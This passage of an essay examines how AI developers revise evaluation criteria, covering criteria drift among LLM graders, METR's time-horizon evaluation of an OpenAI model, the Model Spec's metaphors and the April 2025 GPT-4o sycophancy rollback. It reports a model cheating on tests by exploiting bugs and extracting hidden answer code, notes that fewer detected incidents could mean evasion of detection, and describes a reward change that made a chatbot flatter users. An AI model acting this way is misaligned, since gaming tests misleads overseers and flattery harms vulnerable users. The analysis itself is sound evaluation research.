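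Although the developers needed criteria to grade the answers, they worked those criteria out by grading, which Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to accept an answer if most of its names were proper nouns. Another developer noticed that some answers contained "#Nike" and others "Nike", and began to wonder what the rule about hashtags should be, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

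One participant twice marked an answer as bad without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier marks. Such marks could lead any method that infers what people want from what they have specified, such as Inverse Reward Design, to learn a standard the person no longer held.

The added criteria look like the ones Simon called dormant, because the developers accepted them as soon as an answer brought them to mind. The change from "all" to "most" is harder to classify because the study's evidence fits two explanations. The two developers may have lowered their standards, as Simon expected people to do when good options are scarce. Or they may have decided that an occasional common noun in the list of names does no harm, which is a judgement about what the list is for.

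The sessions lasted about an hour, and most participants worked on a task the researchers had supplied, so some of the drift may have come from people getting used to an unfamiliar task. Shankar and colleagues doubted that more time would have settled the criteria, because the developers had been adjusting them to the behaviour of one model. A different model would make different mistakes and might start the process again. They compared this process to the law, where judges keep refining a standard as new cases come in.

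### A score with a rule for cheating

A standard fixed in advance can also handle some behaviour poorly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy that the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

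The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How testers treat cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester excludes the four cheats. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so these tasks are longer than the model's horizon if cheating counts as failure and shorter if it counts as success. METR also had very few long tasks. According to The Decoder, five of the 228 in its collection were meant to take 16 hours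 or more.

METR had settled how to score cheating before it saw the three figures. It said that counting cheating as failure was its "standard methodology", and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also reported that this was its normal practice. Under that rule, the result was 11.3 hours.

METR did not trust that figure either. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the model look less capable than it is. Counting it as a success can make the model look more capable than it is, because finding a hidden answer is a different skill from writing the program. This model cheated often enough that the choice changed the estimate more than twentyfold. METR could calculate the figure by following its rule, but it still had to judge whether the figure measured what it wanted to know. It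 relied instead on test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

METR did change its frame elsewhere in the evaluation. Cheating and concealing misbehaviour are normally bad signs in a model, but METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported so much of this behaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR therefore couldn't tell from a lower count alone whether the models had improved.

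### Tool, employee, consultant

Developers also set problems in ordinary prose. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as partly an account of what the models already do and partly a target for training and testing them.

The document's 11 April 2025 version called the assistant "fundamentally a tool" and elsewhere compared it to a conscientious employee (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a September 2025 revision compared an assistant that takes actions in the world to a consultant working within a scope the client has agreed to. Each metaphor implies its own account of what has gone wrong, much as the broken bowl did for Schön's planners.

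When a user is mistaken about a medicine, what a chatbot should do depends on what it is compared to. If it is a tool, the user decides what to do with it, and a chatbot that lectures her is defective. If it is like a conscientious employee, it should raise its objection but stop arguing once she has heard it. The Model Spec of April 2025 took roughly this line with a user who insisted that the earth is flat, approving a reply in which the assistant said that scientists disagree with him and that it was not there to persuade him. If the chatbot is like a consultant, its main fault would be exceeding the job, perhaps by cancelling the user's prescription without asking. If OpenAI had compared the assistant to a pharmacist, letting the user leave with a dangerous misunderstanding might have looked like the worst fault.

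The document also contains rules about preventing harm, so the metaphors alone do not settle such cases. It is also unclear whether the metaphors came before the rules. In April 2025, five months before it introduced the consultant metaphor, OpenAI had already told its models not to message a user's colleague on their own initiative to resolve a quarrel. It introduced the metaphor after releasing ChatGPT Agent, which acts on a user's behalf. The metaphor probably expressed a concern that the new product had made more pressing.

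OpenAI has also tried to limit the effects of a comparison that users make themselves, when they see the assistant as a kind of companion. In October 2025 it added guidance discouraging anything that might isolate these users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Someone who uses a good tool for six hours a day may be getting a lot done, but spending that long with a companion could mean that the person is lonely. In August 2026 OpenAI revised its guidance on how assistants should handle false premises, so the company is still working on cases like that of the user with the mistaken belief about her medicine.

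### The flattering update

The best-documented test of the two accounts is an update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, a model it then offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

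OpenAI explained the episode twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first attributed the behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* gave the details on 2 May 2025. OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

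Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 from users, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6. A change in the weights can therefore make the flattering answer win even if nobody has decided that flattery is good.

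The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and none of the tests required for launch measured it. OpenAI sided with the users over the testers, and a week later said that this had been the wrong call.

On one reading, OpenAI unintentionally carried out a frame experiment. It assumed that a good chatbot is one people like, built it, and learned from the result that it wanted something else. In Schön's phrase, the company discovered values it did not know it held until it violated them. On the other reading, OpenAI had held these values all along, but nothing in the launch process prompted anyone to consider them.

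The record favours the second reading, at least for sycophancy. In the Model Spec of 11 April, published two weeks before the update, OpenAI wrote under the heading "Don't be sycophantic" that the assistant should act as a firm sounding board, not a sponge that hands out praise. The Decoder had reported the same wording from an earlier revision, before GPT-4.5 came out. OpenAI had released that revision with a set of prompts for testing whether models followed the document. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how well models follow their developers' published rules, cites the episode as an example of a gap between published rules and model behaviour. The criterion was not fully dormant, since staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company had not made it a condition of release.

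Schön's account better fits the conclusions that OpenAI drew afterwards. The section on sycophancy covered matters such as giving an honest opinion of a haiku, and did not mention anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. Before the episode, the safety tests that could block a launch had dealt mostly with malicious users. Afterwards, OpenAI said that a model's personality could also block a launch, and in October it added guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance. OpenAI had reframed the problem to include troubled users whom the chatbot agreed with too readily, as well as users who wanted help to hurt somebody.

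But OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance before April, so this concern was not new either. The company had not settled how to trade it off against users' approval, and it reversed its priorities after seeing what the first ones had produced. The record therefore suggests that OpenAI already had the criterion and learned from the release how much weight to give it. The main reason for caution is that both accounts come from OpenAI, which wrote them under criticism. A company in that position may well prefer to report a missing test rather than a decision to please its customers.

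### Experimenting on the public

If developers learn how much something matters by releasing a model, any harm from their mistakes falls on the public. Quist worked on tracing paper, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released its update. Restoring the old model took about a day, but if a user had quit a job because the chatbot called the decision brave, the restoration would not bring the job back.

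A defender of Schön can reply that a release need not reach everyone at once. After the episode, OpenAI planned an additional opt-in testing phase. In June 2025 it also withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automatic monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. And some problems may appear only when many people use a system for purposes its makers did not foresee.

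However, a small trial helps only if the developers measure the right thing. OpenAI first gave the GPT-4o update to a small group, and released it partly because the group approved. Flattery is pleasant in the short run, so a trial that asks people whether they liked an answer will tend to miss the harm. The episode is also weak evidence that OpenAI needed a public release to discover the problem, since expert testers had sensed something wrong and the company overruled them. The objection is therefore a good argument against releasing a model to find out what more careful testing could have shown. It is a weaker argument against changing the criteria once a model is in use, because keeping a bad criterion would expose the public to more of the same harm.

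### Moving the standard

A developer who may revise the criteria after seeing the results can always change them to fit what it built. The two participants who relaxed "all" to "most" did no harm, since they were working with a list of names from tweets. But a company with a launch date could relax the criteria for a safety test in the same way, and that could cause harm.

One reply is that people can change a standard without hiding the old one. METR published all three of its estimates, so anyone who prefers the usual rule can use it. OpenAI dates the versions of its Model Spec, so outsiders can see what it has changed. A reviewer can also score a new model by both the old and new criteria, and demand a much better explanation when a model passes the new criteria but would have failed the old ones. OpenAI's change after the GPT-4o episode gave it more reasons to hold a model back, which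 makes it easier to believe that the company had learned something.

The reply depends on outsiders being able to see both standards. OpenAI promised to let qualitative judgements block a launch even when the numbers look good, a policy that would probably have stopped the GPT-4o update. But outsiders can't check a tester's feeling that a model is slightly off, or find out how often the company overrules such judgements. Even METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval before publication, because it drew on confidential information. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

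### Whether technical work can be kept apart from values

Changing the weight of a reward signal is ordinary engineering, but one such change affected how a chatbot treated people in distress. CarCorp's analysts proposed the 500 line to make awkward data easier to use, and it would have affected who heard back about a car loan. If choices like these involve value judgments, it is hard to see how engineers could leave those judgments to somebody else.

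*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that mathematics alone cannot settle what it means for an AI system to be safe. It distinguishes two situations that a developer could easily confuse. Under "normative uncertainty", the system must learn something it doesn't yet know in order to behave well, as with the robot that had never encountered lava. Under "normative indeterminacy", people have no prior standard or consensus for the system to learn. A chatbot that has to balance warmth against candour may be in this position, and asking people more questions won't reveal a standard that none of them has.

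*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* takes the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks two options can be "on a par". Such options are comparable and the choice between them matters, but neither is better and they are not equal. An earlier paper with the same main title (2019) contrasts this with the views that all values can be ranked, that the relations between them are inherently fuzzy, and that they can't be compared at all.

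We can tell whether two options are equal or on a par by slightly improving one of them. Suppose a company can't choose between a frank chatbot and a warm one. If the two were equal, making the frank one slightly franker would settle the choice. If the company is still torn, the two weren't equal. No single weighted score can represent this, because two scores are either different or tied, and any improvement that counts would break a tie. A programmer could instead use a range of weights and have the program report that neither chatbot wins on all of them. That would correctly describe the choice as hard, but somebody would still have to make it.

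Chang's view also suggests where a new criterion might come from, which neither Simon nor Schön explained well. She holds that when the reasons for two options are on a par, a person can create a new reason by committing to a feature of one of them. The family who chose the grandmother's front door might have made independence matter more by deciding to be the kind of family that gives things up for it. If so, they saw in the drawing something they could commit to, rather than remembering a criterion they already had. This works best when the people who make the commitment also live in the house. When OpenAI commits itself to candour, it does so for hundreds of millions of people who may have committed themselves to something else. Dobbe and colleagues treat hard choices in AI as political because the people with a stake in the result have different interests and unequal power.

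To keep technical work separate from these choices, engineers could stop whenever a technical decision affects people's interests and refer it to someone with the authority to decide. This rule is sensible, but it works only if somebody recognises that the decision affects people's interests, and at CarCorp nobody seems to have done so. OpenAI did recognise that it had a decision to make about the update, but by then training had already favoured flattery.

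The rule also assigns responsibility without fixing the order of the work. A board, a regulator or the public can keep authority over ends and still expect engineers to keep coming back with questions that nobody could have asked at the start. Technical rationality also assumes that the ends are complete before the technical work begins. That assumption was reasonable for the ten known failures that Anthropic gave to its automated researchers, but not for a chatbot whose makers did not yet know how many people would ask it for personal advice.

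Dobbe and colleagues want developers to set up channels through which the people affected can help shape the criteria. They especially value dissent, by which they mean a new kind of feedback that challenges the agreement a system rests on. A thumbs-down button is a poor channel for dissent, because a user can reject an answer with it but can't object to OpenAI training a chatbot on people's approval. OpenAI has since tried something broader. Its September 2025 revision drew on public input from what it calls a Collective Alignment process, though the company still chose what to adopt. The people who gave CarCorp their details had no such channel, and they couldn't have objected to the line at 500 without knowing it existed.
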